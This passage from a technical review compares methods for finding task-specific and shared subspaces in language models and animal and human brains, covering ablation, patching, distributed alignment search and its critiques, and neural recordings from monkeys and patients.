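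Differences in vocabulary, such as physical problems mentioning objects and social problems mentioning people, do not seem to fully explain the separation between domains. Clustering the prompts by the similarity of their words or sentences recovered the four domains much less well than neuron overlap did, and GPT-2 Small, which fails the reasoning tasks, separated only language from the other domains. However, these controls compare the prompts, not the answers. The attributions come from the last token before the answer, so some of the shared neurons may help to output numbers or names of emotions, much as the late logic subspace carried the choice between two digits. This is unlikely to explain all of the overlap in formal reasoning, where the answers include numbers, ordinary words and "yes" or "no".

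### How both results can hold

Han and colleagues find partial specialization in neurons, while Saha and colleagues find almost none in the vision and language models they tested. The difference probably comes partly from which activations they analysed. An MLP applies its activation function to each hidden neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special role. Saha and colleagues analysed the output of a late layer, averaged over the tokens of a sentence. That output is in the residual stream, whose coordinates have no comparable role, so a split by coordinate will probably fail there even if the functions occupy perfectly separate subspaces.

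The studies also compared different functions. Han and colleagues count grammatical agreement and word meanings as parts of one language domain, so their result provides little evidence about whether syntax and meaning separate from each other. Two domains could have partly separate neurons while functions within a domain separate only by subspace.

Model size may also matter. Saha and colleagues' language models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, while the smallest of Han and colleagues' six main models has 24 billion. Applying the three levels to the MLP neurons of a large model, using Han and colleagues' tasks, would show how much a rotation adds to what can be learned from the neurons alone.

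### Finding subspaces without naming the functions

All of these methods need a researcher to choose the functions in advance. Huang and Hahn developed an alternative, neighbour distance minimization, which uses only a model's activations. It learns a rotation R and splits the rotated space into subspaces, so as to minimize

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖Rₛhₙ − Rₛhₙ*‖

Here Rₛ is the set of rows of R that belong to subspace s, N is the number of activations, and hₙ* is the activation closest to hₙ within that subspace.

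Short distances reveal separate variables because activations that share a variable's value have the same position on that variable's axis. Suppose a model stores one of ten colours along one axis and one of ten shapes along a perpendicular axis. Among 50 random activations, nearly every one shares its colour with another, so its nearest neighbour on the colour axis is at distance zero. The same is true for shape. If we rotate the axes by an arbitrary angle, each of the 100 combinations gets its own position on each axis, and most activations no longer have an exact match.

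The method starts with subspaces of 32 dimensions. During training, it estimates how much information each pair of subspaces shares, merges pairs that share too much, and stops when no such pairs remain.

Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 Small, for which earlier studies had worked out how the model performs two simple tasks. They changed one piece of information in the input, such as the previous word or a person's name, and patched one subspace at a time. If a single subspace holds the information, patching it should produce nearly all of the effect. In one test, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 points, while patching any other subspace lowered it by at most 5.4 points.

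Huang and Hahn measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of the effect. Their subspaces averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering features from sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many rarely active features), at most 0.38 for PCA, and 0.21 for random rotations. The clustered features did better on two of the tests before adjusting for the size and variance of the subspaces. Huang and Hahn chose their settings using the same five tests, and 0.71 is the best result from 24 combinations. The median is 0.63 and only two combinations fall below 0.56, so the advantage over the other methods doesn't depend on choosing the best combination.

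The method also found something close to a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the same sentence for the model to complete. The intact model repeats the falsehood about 60% of the time and otherwise answers from its training. Huang and Hahn ran a second prompt that replaced Planck's name with an invented one, for which training could provide no answer, and patched in a 256-dimensional subspace from that run. The model then always repeated the falsehood. When they instead replaced only the first mention of the name, which breaks the link to the false statement, patching this subspace had no effect. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern. Nobody has traced the full mechanism in this model, so each subspace's role is less certain than in GPT-2.

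The subspaces correspond to pieces of information, not tasks. At one layer of GPT-2 Small, separate subspaces hold the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. Many tasks might use the previous-word subspace, but only ablating it across tasks could show whether it is task-general. Because the method allows only rotations, it would also miss functions that can be separated only by other linear transformations, like motion and colour in the recurrent networks.

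### Small transformers learn to split their world into parts

If subspaces for separate variables appear without anyone designing them, something in training must favour them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using transformers trained on artificial data. The data come from five hidden processes that run side by side, each emitting a symbol at every step. The transformer receives only a single number from 0 to 431 that stands for the combination of all five symbols, with no indication that the number has parts.

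To predict the next number, the model has to track the state of every process. Two such processes could be a traffic light with three colours and weather with three conditions. A joint representation needs a probability for each of the nine combinations, which takes eight numbers because the probabilities add up to 1. If the two are independent, tracking them separately takes two numbers each, or four in total. For Shai and colleagues' five processes, the joint representation takes 242 dimensions and the separate one takes 10.

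After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results. To find each process's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied that process's symbols and kept the other processes' symbols fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they were nearly perpendicular. Before training they overlapped heavily.

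Tracking the processes separately loses no information as long as they remain independent given the numbers in the input. Shai and colleagues broke this condition by replacing some of the numbers, each of which carries information about all five processes, with random numbers that carry none. The model can't determine which numbers are random, so its best estimate for one process depends on its estimates for the others, and separate subspaces can't represent that dependence.

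The models learned separate subspaces anyway. At every noise level, their activations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise they stayed close to that number, and with more noise they later expanded and the models' predictions improved. Nearly perpendicular subspaces in a trained model therefore don't prove that the things they represent are independent in the data. The model may have learned the separation early in training as a simplification, and kept it because dropping it would have improved its predictions too little.

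## How the model studies compare and what their tests leave open

The table compares eight studies by how they chose and tested their directions, because the angles between directions aren't enough to show whether a model keeps two functions separate.

| Study | What it separates | Basis for choosing directions | Interventions | Control subspaces | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in small transformers | Average activation per task; damage to rare tasks | Ablation, moves within the task plane | Random, same rank | New sequences and sources |
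| Kean and Boix-Adsera | Judging arguments and other abilities | Behaviour (the intact model's answers) | Ablation, retention | None | New phrasings, nonwords, eight other tasks |
| Shao and colleagues | What many tasks share while answering | Variance present in every task | Ablation, patching back | Unshared directions, matched in rank or amount removed | Benchmarks, including tasks left out of the search |
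| Sharma and colleagues | Categories of refusal | Contrast between two instructions | Ablation | Random, same rank | Same and other categories |
| Xu and colleagues | What layers have in common | Patterns that many layers share | Ablation, retention, patching | Random, same rank | Other sets of examples |
| Grant and colleagues | A robot's goals and movements | Contrast between tasks | Patching | Random edits, for the instruction only | Pairs of tasks in one scene |
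| Saha and colleagues | Pairs of functions | Trained readouts or minimal pairs | Ablation, in recurrent networks only | Random maps, shuffled targets | New trials, overlapping tasks |
| Huang and Hahn | Variables that nobody named in advance | Distances between neighbouring activations | Patching | Random rotations, PCA | Known variables in GPT-2 Small |

In most of the studies that examined several depths, separation is clearest in the middle of the network and fades near the output. Yan and colleagues' two subspaces stop dissociating in the last layer, Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic subspace comes to represent a choice between digits, and Shao and colleagues' shared component seems to hold the answer in late layers. This fading is unsurprising because every task has to produce its answer through the same output.

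The ranks run from 1 to more than a thousand, but they measure different things, and none of them measures how many dimensions a task takes up. Kean and Boix-Adsera look for the fewest dimensions that preserve one verdict, while Xu and colleagues count every pattern that the layers share beyond chance. Yan and colleagues' rank follows from the number of familiar tasks, and Shao and colleagues' rank follows from a variance threshold.

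The methods of choosing directions also identify different things. Methods based on variance identify where activations move, those based on contrast identify what differs between two conditions (including their wording), and those based on behaviour identify what is enough to produce an output. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest checking whether a selection of principal components works as well as their trained directions. If it does, the variance already contains the information their search has to learn.

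### Swapping the value of a named variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. The researcher writes down a small algorithm, picks one of its variables, and looks for a subspace that behaves like that variable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the central step as

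ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h_base + D W h_source]

W is an invertible matrix that changes the coordinates, and D keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. The new activation takes the variable from the source run and everything else from the base run. Training adjusts W, with the model's weights fixed, to make the model give the output the algorithm would give after the same swap. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce this output.

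GPT-2 Small can complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One hypothesis is that it represents whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in the other position. If so, replacing this variable's value with the value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should change the answer to "John". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in the residual stream where this swap had the predicted result about 70% of the time (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*).

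### A patch that works for the wrong reason

A patch can have the predicted effect even when the model doesn't normally use the patched direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with an activation that has two coordinates. The first is −1 for one prompt and 1 for another, but no later component uses it, so they call its direction disconnected. The second is 0 for both prompts, but later components would respond if it changed, so they call its direction dormant. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output.

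Patching along the diagonal v = (0.707, 0.707) from the source (1, 0) into the base (−1, 0) gives a different result. The source's component along v is 0.707 and the base's is −0.707, so the patch adds 1.414v, or (1, 1), to the base, giving (0, 1). The source and base differ only in the disconnected coordinate, but the patch also changes the dormant coordinate from 0 to 1, which changes the output.

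Like patching, ablation and retention can mislead by giving the same results for different directions. Makelov and colleagues describe a network with three hidden units that turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which is x. The third unit appears to carry the signal. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But patching along the diagonal of the first two units instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. Ablating the diagonal leaves (x/2, −x/2, x) and gives an output of 0, as ablating the third unit does. Retaining only the diagonal leaves (x/2, x/2, 0) and gives an output of x, as retaining only the third unit does.

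Makelov and colleagues then used DAS on GPT-2 Small to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the hidden layer of an MLP and one in the residual stream. A matrix compresses the hidden layer's 3,072 units into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the layer's dimensions are disconnected from the MLP's output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

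| What they patched | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depends on its disconnected part, and patching the whole hidden layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything, so for the first check Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three important attention heads cannot read. They also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers.

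Most of the language-model studies in the first table intervene on the residual stream. The danger is smaller there because everything that earlier layers pass on at a given token goes through the stream. Some danger remains because information can stay in the stream after the last component that uses it.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a direction both sides accept would also fail Makelov and colleagues' test. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit fails the test.

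This calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line the remainder spans, so they rescale it to length 1. The rescaling removes the mismatch, which Wu and colleagues expect it to enlarge, and the output reaches 5. The diagonal then passes the test as well, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. The toy network therefore can't show that the test separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating its hidden coordinates would give the diagonal the third unit's role.

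Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a model's preference can fall by half without changing its answer, as when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 prefers the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 46.7% of that preference on the logarithmic scale lowers it to about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer.

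Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could encode "give the other answer" and might not work for any other fact.

Both sides accept that patching can activate something that ordinary inputs leave inactive. This matters, whatever we call it, because the terms task-specific and task-general describe what a model does on its own. A patch is more convincing if it still works without the part of the direction that later weights ignore, if patching the whole component has a similar effect, and if known components write to the direction. Makelov and colleagues confirmed all three for their residual-stream direction.

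### Activations that the model never produces

The second unit of the three-unit network is zero for every input, so the patched activation (3, 2, 1) lies outside the network's normal range. This problem is common. Grant, Han and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder reconstructions, DAS, and patching with average differences all produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

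In one of their examples, a hidden unit outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ when this sum is positive and zero otherwise. It outputs zero for every natural input of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes to the input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then outputs 0.5, which alone flips the classification to the intended class. The flip depends on a unit that plays no part in natural classifications, although the result seems to confirm how the network tells the classes apart.

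Unnatural activations don't undermine a claim about behaviour if what is unusual about them doesn't affect later layers. Retention is especially risky because it fixes thousands of dimensions at the same values for every token. Removing a component by a factor above 1, as Yan and colleagues do, carries a similar risk, as does setting a component to zero when its average is far from zero.

Grant, Han and colleagues partly address this problem by adding a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version of this loss used on its own reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also transferred better to classes left out of training. But a patch can still activate an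 unusual unit even when the distance is smaller. Researchers should report the distance and repeat the intervention in several contexts, because a patch that looks harmless in one context can change the answer in another.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any hypothesis

DAS normally uses a linear map, but some information may be encoded nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly, an unrestricted map can then recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm on it, and choose an activation that makes the network produce the required output.

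In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to reach 100% interchange accuracy on the task with two names in language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a linear map, which may miss real structure, and a flexible one, which may find structure that isn't there. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model at least shows how much of the score comes from the map.

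This theorem does not apply to linear decompositions, but they are still not unique. For example, the result of a skewed removal depends on which other direction the researcher chose to hold fixed.

Sufficient subspaces need not be unique either. Suppose a model writes a verdict, 1 or −1, along each of two perpendicular directions, and later layers use the sign of the two values' sum. Keeping only one of these directions, or only the diagonal between them, preserves the answer, so three searches could find three different rank-1 subspaces. Repeating the search from different starting points shows whether it settles on the same directions. Kean and Boix-Adsera plot the results of three such runs per model and find clusters of arguments, but similar clusters can appear along different directions.

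### Backup computation

In the same example, removing one copy of the verdict leaves the other, so the answer doesn't change. Some models also have later components that are normally inactive but can compensate for an ablation, a finding Makelov and colleagues cite from McGrath and colleagues (2023).

Backup components can make a subspace look more specific than it is. If two tasks use the same subspace but only one of them has a backup, ablation will harm only the other. A second ablation can check for this by holding later components at their values from the intact run so that they can't compensate. This also blocks effects that normally pass through those components, so the second ablation should supplement the ordinary one rather than replace it.

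### Layers and ranks chosen after seeing the results

Kean and Boix-Adsera searched 15 depths in each model at several ranks, and their main comparison uses one combination of depth and rank per model. With 256 test items, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The highest of 15 independent scores would typically be about 5 points above average, so selection can't explain a fall of nearly 50 points on logic. Selection could more easily make the control tasks look unharmed, because a researcher can pick the layer where accuracy on them falls least. The chosen layers are close to where probes can first detect validity, which gives some independent support for the choice.

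Fixing the layers in advance, as Yan and colleagues did in their repeat experiments, removes the problem. So does choosing the settings on some tasks and reporting results on others. The conditions used for selection must also match those of the final test. Shao and colleagues ranked 260 steering vectors by their effect at the prompt and by their effect during decoding, then compared both rankings with the vectors' usefulness on held-out decoding examples. Across four groups of vectors, the correlation with usefulness was between −0.37 and 0.17 for the prompt ranking and between 0.59 and 0.77 for the decoding ranking.

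Results from a few models may also not carry over to others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 tasks in up to 36 models. They tried every layer and, for function vectors, many steering strengths and attention head counts. Many models still showed no improvement, and some got worse.

### Too few control tasks

If removing a subspace harms none of eight randomly chosen tasks, we can be 95% confident only that it harms fewer than about 31% of all tasks of that kind. With 46 tasks, the number in Han and colleagues' study of neurons, the limit falls to about 6%. Real control tasks are not a random sample, and these limits are too low if researchers choose tasks unlike the target.

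The best control tasks closely resemble the target task but don't require the ability being studied. For a logic subspace, the control could be plain true-or-false statements. Kean and Boix-Adsera make a similar point about brain imaging, where researchers try to compare conditions that differ in only one respect.

### Components whose role changes with the task

Ablating a component may harm several tasks even if the component does something different in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that state which links exist among points A, B and C. They kept the stated links the same and asked either whether a path leads from A through B to C or whether A links directly to C.

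The researchers made small changes to the output of one attention head and measured how later parts of the model responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the instruction from the path to the direct link more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. The pattern of influence changed in all five models.

In two of the models, the researchers also kept the instruction unchanged and added the average difference between the activations for two instructions. The models switched to reading a different fact, and the same heads began to respond to it. A linear map of one head's influence on another predicted responses better when it came from the current condition than when it averaged both. The error fell by 53.6% in Gemma-2-9B but only 5.0% in Qwen3-14B, so the importance of context varies a lot between models.

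A subspace could meet the ablation standard for being task-general while carrying different information in different tasks. To test this, researchers could patch the subspace's value from one task into another and check whether the output changes as expected if the subspace carries the same information in both.

### Steering and decoding can disagree

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared function vectors with the logit lens on 12 tasks in six models. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier activation to see which tokens it makes most likely. Steering counted as successful if the model got more than 10% of answers right. Decoding counted as successful if, at some layer, the correct token was among the top ten in more than 10% of examples.

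Steering succeeded and decoding failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and the reverse happened in three. The two measures agreed in most cases, but neither can replace the other.

The logit lens tests whether the answer can be read from an activation, whereas a function vector may encode which task to perform. This would explain why the vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the lens found correct answers only in layers 28 to 32. Even vectors with over 90% accuracy favoured an incoherent mix of tokens. A trained probe might still decode the task from the same activations, so "not decodable" applies only to the logit lens. Nadaf also reports the best steering accuracy over all layers and strengths, which biases the comparison towards steering.

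Nadaf's vectors worked about as well across prompt styles as within a style. Those styles are all open-ended, so this result doesn't contradict Opiełka and colleagues, who found the largest difference between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

A direction can steer a model successfully on a task without being specific to that task. Shao and colleagues found that steering vectors for three tasks had about 40% of their length inside the shared subspace. Removing that part weakened steering on yes-or-no questions about passages but strengthened it on sentiment classification.

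### Tests that would justify the two terms

Because both terms rest on ablation, retention is useful but not essential. To call a subspace task-specific, researchers would need at least to:

1. Choose the layer, rank and directions on one set of prompts, then measure the effects on another without changing them.
2. Set the component to its average, and do the same for a subspace fitted to a second task and matched in the amount removed. Each removal should harm its own task and largely spare the other.
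3. Test close relatives of the target task and tasks with the same answer format, and change the target's answer labels. If a related task seems unharmed, check for a backup.
4. Patch in the component from another input and check that the output changes as predicted, while the activation stays within its natural range.

The search for a task-general subspace should leave out whole tasks. If the subspace is task-general, replacing the activations' component in it with the average should harm performance on most of the held-out tasks much more than a control that removes the same amount. Patching that component from one task into another would show whether the subspace carries the same kind of information in both.

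Nobody has yet run all of these tests on one subspace. Yan and colleagues come closest for task-specific subspaces. They find a double dissociation that holds when the layers are fixed, and they predicted the effect of a patch. But their controls match only the rank, and their main removal tests reverse the component instead of just removing it. Shao and colleagues come closest for a task-general subspace. They use held-out tasks and controls matched for the amount removed, but they set the component to zero instead of to its average.

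## Shared and task-specific subspaces in animal and human brains

Neuroscientists also ask whether tasks share subspaces, but they cannot delete a direction from a living brain as easily as from a model. Most of their evidence comes from comparing neural activity recorded during several tasks. How much the tasks share varies between brain regions, and researchers define sharing differently depending on the method they use.

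### From spikes and scans to a subspace

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes, which electrodes can record from tens to hundreds of neurons at once. Researchers count each neuron's spikes in a short window, such as a tenth of a second. The resulting list of firing rates corresponds to a model's activation, with d equal to the number of recorded neurons. They can then find a subspace with PCA, or take the direction along which a classifier separates two conditions.

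To get more neurons, researchers often combine recordings from different days into a pseudopopulation, matching trials that had similar stimuli and outcomes. This loses any coordination between neurons recorded on different days.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each of which pools the activity of thousands of neurons or more. This pooling can hide a shared subspace. In *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026) simulated grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations and keep the same subspace in different environments, and averaged their activity into artificial voxels. The shared subspace was detectable when they grouped cells with similar firing locations, but not when they grouped cells at random and added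 noise. Failing to find a shared subspace with fMRI is therefore weak evidence that two tasks use different subspaces.

Mark and colleagues ran PCA on activity from one task and measured how much variance the same components explained in another task. Unlike GCCA, this method doesn't require matching items. In the human entorhinal cortex, they found shared patterns between two tasks whose images formed hexagonal networks of different sizes, but no clear evidence of sharing when the images formed clusters.

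Chance overlap is a bigger problem in brain recordings than in language models because d is much smaller. By the k/d rule, a random subspace of rank 10 captures 0.2% of an activation's squared length when d is 4,096, but 20% when d is 50.

### Training a classifier in one task and testing it in another

In cross-task decoding, researchers train a classifier on recordings from one task and test it on recordings from another. A linear probe for colour classifies a list of firing rates x as "red" if w·x + b is positive and "green" if it is negative. If the probe also works in the second task, colour affects activity along the direction w in both.

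Accuracy can be above chance even when the two tasks use different directions. Suppose red and green trials are centred one unit either side of a midpoint, with random variation of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The best classifier is right 84% of the time. If the second task encodes colour along a direction 60 degrees away, the same classifier is right 69% of the time on that task, and at 80 degrees it is right 57% of the time. With enough trials, any of these results would be statistically significant.

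The classifier can also fail on the second task even though the colour direction has not changed. If average activity shifts between tasks, the threshold set by b may be wrong for the second task, and the classifier may label every stimulus red.

### Three tasks built from common parts

In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two macaque monkeys on three related tasks. On each trial, the monkey saw a coloured shape and responded by looking at one of four targets. The shapes were blends of a "bunny" and a "tee", and the colours ranged from red to green.

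| Task | What the monkey judges | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Shape task | Shape | Bunny: upper left; tee: lower right |
| Colour task A | Colour | Green: upper left; red: lower right |
| Colour task B | Colour | Green: lower left; red: upper right |

Colour task A therefore combines the judgement from colour task B with the responses from the shape task. The monkeys got no cue about the current task and had to infer it from rewards. Their accuracy was 77% to 83% on the shape task and colour task A, and 92% on colour task B, which they could recognize by its unique pair of targets.

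The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five regions, including 480 in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in flexible behaviour. There, a classifier trained on colour in task B could decode colour in task A from 65 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, and one trained on task A could decode colour in task B from 84 milliseconds. A classifier for the response also transferred between the shape task and colour task A, from 128 milliseconds. All of these results had P < 0.001 in permutation tests, which shuffle the data to break the link between activity and the variable of interest. The tests show that some information transfers between tasks, but not that the tasks encode it along the same directions.

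Eye movements could explain the transfer of colour, because both colour tasks required looking right for red and left for green. Tafazoli and colleagues report that the result held after they controlled for movement. The shared colour signal also appeared 63 milliseconds before the shared response signal. The weak colour signal in the shape task, where colour did not determine the response, also generalized between that task and colour task A.

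In the other regions, colour codes were more task-specific. Transfer was weaker and later in the frontal eye fields, the parietal cortex and the inferior temporal cortex. In the striatum, a structure below the cortex, colour was decodable within a task but did not transfer significantly. Part of this contrast may arise because the other regions supplied only 64 to 239 neurons each. The response code transferred in all five regions.

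*Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain* (2026) reports that primates reused a decision-related subspace but not the stimulus-related one, so tasks do not always share a sensory code.

### Does belief about the task control the shared subspaces?

Before each stimulus appeared, prefrontal activity carried information about which task the monkey expected. Tafazoli and colleagues trained a classifier on this activity to distinguish the shape task from colour task A, using trials late in each block, when the monkeys were performing well. They then applied it to the start of colour task A, in blocks where the monkeys had last used that task's targets for the shape task.

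Between trials 40 and 110, the classifier's accuracy rose from 42% to 54% as the monkeys gradually stopped expecting the shape task. Over the same trials, accuracy in decoding colour from the shared subspace rose from 64% to 69% (P = 0.048), and accuracy in decoding shape fell from 53% to 49% (P = 0.036). The strength of the task signal also predicted the strength of the colour signal (P = 0.048). The researchers conclude that a monkey's belief about the task scales the relevant representations up and the irrelevant ones down.

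The changes are small, and two signals that both rise during a block can be correlated even if neither influences the other. When the monkeys had most recently used those targets for colour task A, the task signal strengthened by 13 points over the same trials and the monkeys' performance improved, but decoding from the shared colour subspace stayed about the same (63% and 62%). Belief may set the strength of the shared signal when a monkey has to abandon a wrong expectation, but it does not seem to do so in every block.

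### Five ways of walking

The tasks in *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* (Borgognon, Macellari and colleagues, 2025) differ in how the animal moves rather than in what it has to judge. Two macaques walked along a corridor, across an uneven ladder, over stairs, over obstacles and on a treadmill. Electrodes recorded activity in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps plan movements; the primary motor cortex, which helps carry them out; and the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position.

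The researchers used demixed PCA to find directions dominated either by what the tasks have in common or by how they differ. Suppose that when the foot lands, activity along one direction is 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 units above its overall average in the five tasks. The task-independent part is the mean, 5, and the task-dependent parts are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Repeating this calculation throughout the stride gives the variance due to each part. A direction counts as task-independent if the task-independent part accounts for more than half of the variance.

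| Region | Variance in the task-independent subspace | Chance level | Level expected if tasks did not differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary somatosensory cortex | 68% | 7% | 92% |
| Primary motor cortex | 56% | 5% | 93% |
| Dorsal premotor cortex | 20% | 4% | 92% |

Borgognon and colleagues estimated the chance level by shifting the activity in each stride and recording channel by a random amount, which destroyed any common timing. They calculated the last column by repeatedly sampling strides from one task and treating the samples as different tasks. The differences between regions are large compared with either baseline.

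"Task-independent" is a stricter label here than "task-general", because two tasks can use the same direction but produce different activity along it, and demixed PCA would classify that direction as task-dependent. In the premotor cortex, one task's main components captured on average 38% as much of a second task's variance as the second task's own components did. Four random directions among the 48 recording channels would capture about 8%, so even there the tasks do not use entirely separate dimensions.

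Much of what the five tasks share is probably the rhythm of stepping. The researchers trained a decoder on corridor walking to detect when the foot landed and lifted, then tested it on the other tasks. Removing the leading task-independent directions from the decoder's input greatly reduced its accuracy. Removing task-dependent directions made no difference in the two primary areas and slightly improved accuracy in the premotor cortex. For detailed muscle activity and joint movements, however, decoding accuracy depended more on how much variance was removed than on whether the directions were task-independent or task-dependent.

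### Shared dimensions in the human hippocampus

Unrelated tasks are a harder test of sharing than walking tasks, which have an obvious common element. *Distinct tasks engage a shared neural subspace in human hippocampus and anterior cingulate cortex* (2026), a preprint, reports recordings from eleven patients performing three tasks. The two regions are associated with generalization and cognitive control. About half of the dimensions in the task subspaces were shared, mainly those that contained most of the shared covariance (the tendency of neurons to vary together).

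The preprint's abstract gives no chance level for this figure. Random directions are a weak baseline here too, because the same few neurons may fire most variably in every task, even if they do something different each time. A better baseline would preserve how much each neuron varies but shuffle the relationships between neurons. Changes in alertness could also make many neurons vary together in all three tasks without carrying any information the tasks need.

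Tasks can share a subspace even when some single neurons change what they represent from one task to another. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations across spatial and memory tasks* (2023) compared a memory task with a navigation task in five patients. Some neurons represented the same thing in both tasks, some responded in only one, and others switched what they represented.

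### When conflicting tasks get perpendicular axes

Two tasks that share a subspace can interfere with each other when they require different responses to the same stimulus. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, studied how learning might prevent this interference. They trained small networks to report the horizontal position of a blob in one context and its vertical position in another. The networks each had one hidden layer and differed in the size of their random initial weights.

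With large initial weights, learning is "lazy". The hidden layer starts as a random mixture of the inputs and barely changes, while training mostly adjusts the output weights. With small initial weights, learning is "rich", and training reshapes the hidden layer to suit the tasks. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks were more robust to noise and needed only three of their six main components to maintain accuracy, compared with eight of nine in lazy networks.

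Lazy and rich learning produce different geometries in the hidden layer. Lazy networks represent both positions in both contexts, like points on a grid. Rich networks mostly represent the relevant position and compress the irrelevant one. The axes for horizontal and vertical position are perpendicular in both kinds of network, as they are in the input, so rich learning adds the compression but does not create the right angle.

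A network can compress the irrelevant feature by switching units off. Suppose x and y are the two positions, each between −1 and 1, and c is 2 in the horizontal task and −2 in the vertical task. Two hidden units compute

unit 1 = max(0, x + c)

unit 2 = max(0, y − c)

Their outputs are (x + 2, 0) in the horizontal task and (0, y + 2) in the vertical task. The activations for the two tasks therefore lie along perpendicular lines, and each line contains only the feature relevant to that task.

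In rich networks, up to about 60% of hidden units responded in only one task. Silencing these units reduced accuracy to about 70%, which is consistent with using one compromise rule for both tasks. Silencing units that responded in both tasks did not reduce accuracy. Silencing the units specific to one task impaired only that task.

This arrangement therefore depends on how the network learns. Conflict between tasks is not enough to produce it, since lazy networks solve the same problem without it. Penalizing large weights during training can also produce it in a network that starts with large weights.

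### Testing the theory with brain scans

To test whether people's brains show the same geometry, Flesch and colleagues asked 32 people to decide whether to plant trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness. Only leafiness mattered in one context and only branchiness in the other. Participants had to discover this from feedback, and their average accuracy rose from 64% before training to 88% in the scanner.

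The researchers used representational similarity analysis to measure how much the voxel patterns differed between every pair of conditions, then compared these differences with those predicted by different geometries. Under a grid geometry, the patterns would differ along both features in both contexts. Under the orthogonal geometry, they would differ mainly along the feature relevant to each context. Under a parallel geometry, both contexts would share a single axis for "plant" and "don't plant".

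In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the orthogonal geometry fitted well (t = 8.18), while the grid and parallel geometries did not (t = 0.60 and t = −1.31). The t value measures how consistently a geometry's fit exceeded zero across participants. Results were similar in the posterior parietal and mid-cingulate cortex. In early visual cortex, a model based only on branchiness, regardless of the task, fitted best. Participants whose prefrontal patterns fitted the orthogonal geometry better also kept the two rules more separate in their choices (Kendall's τ = 0.38).

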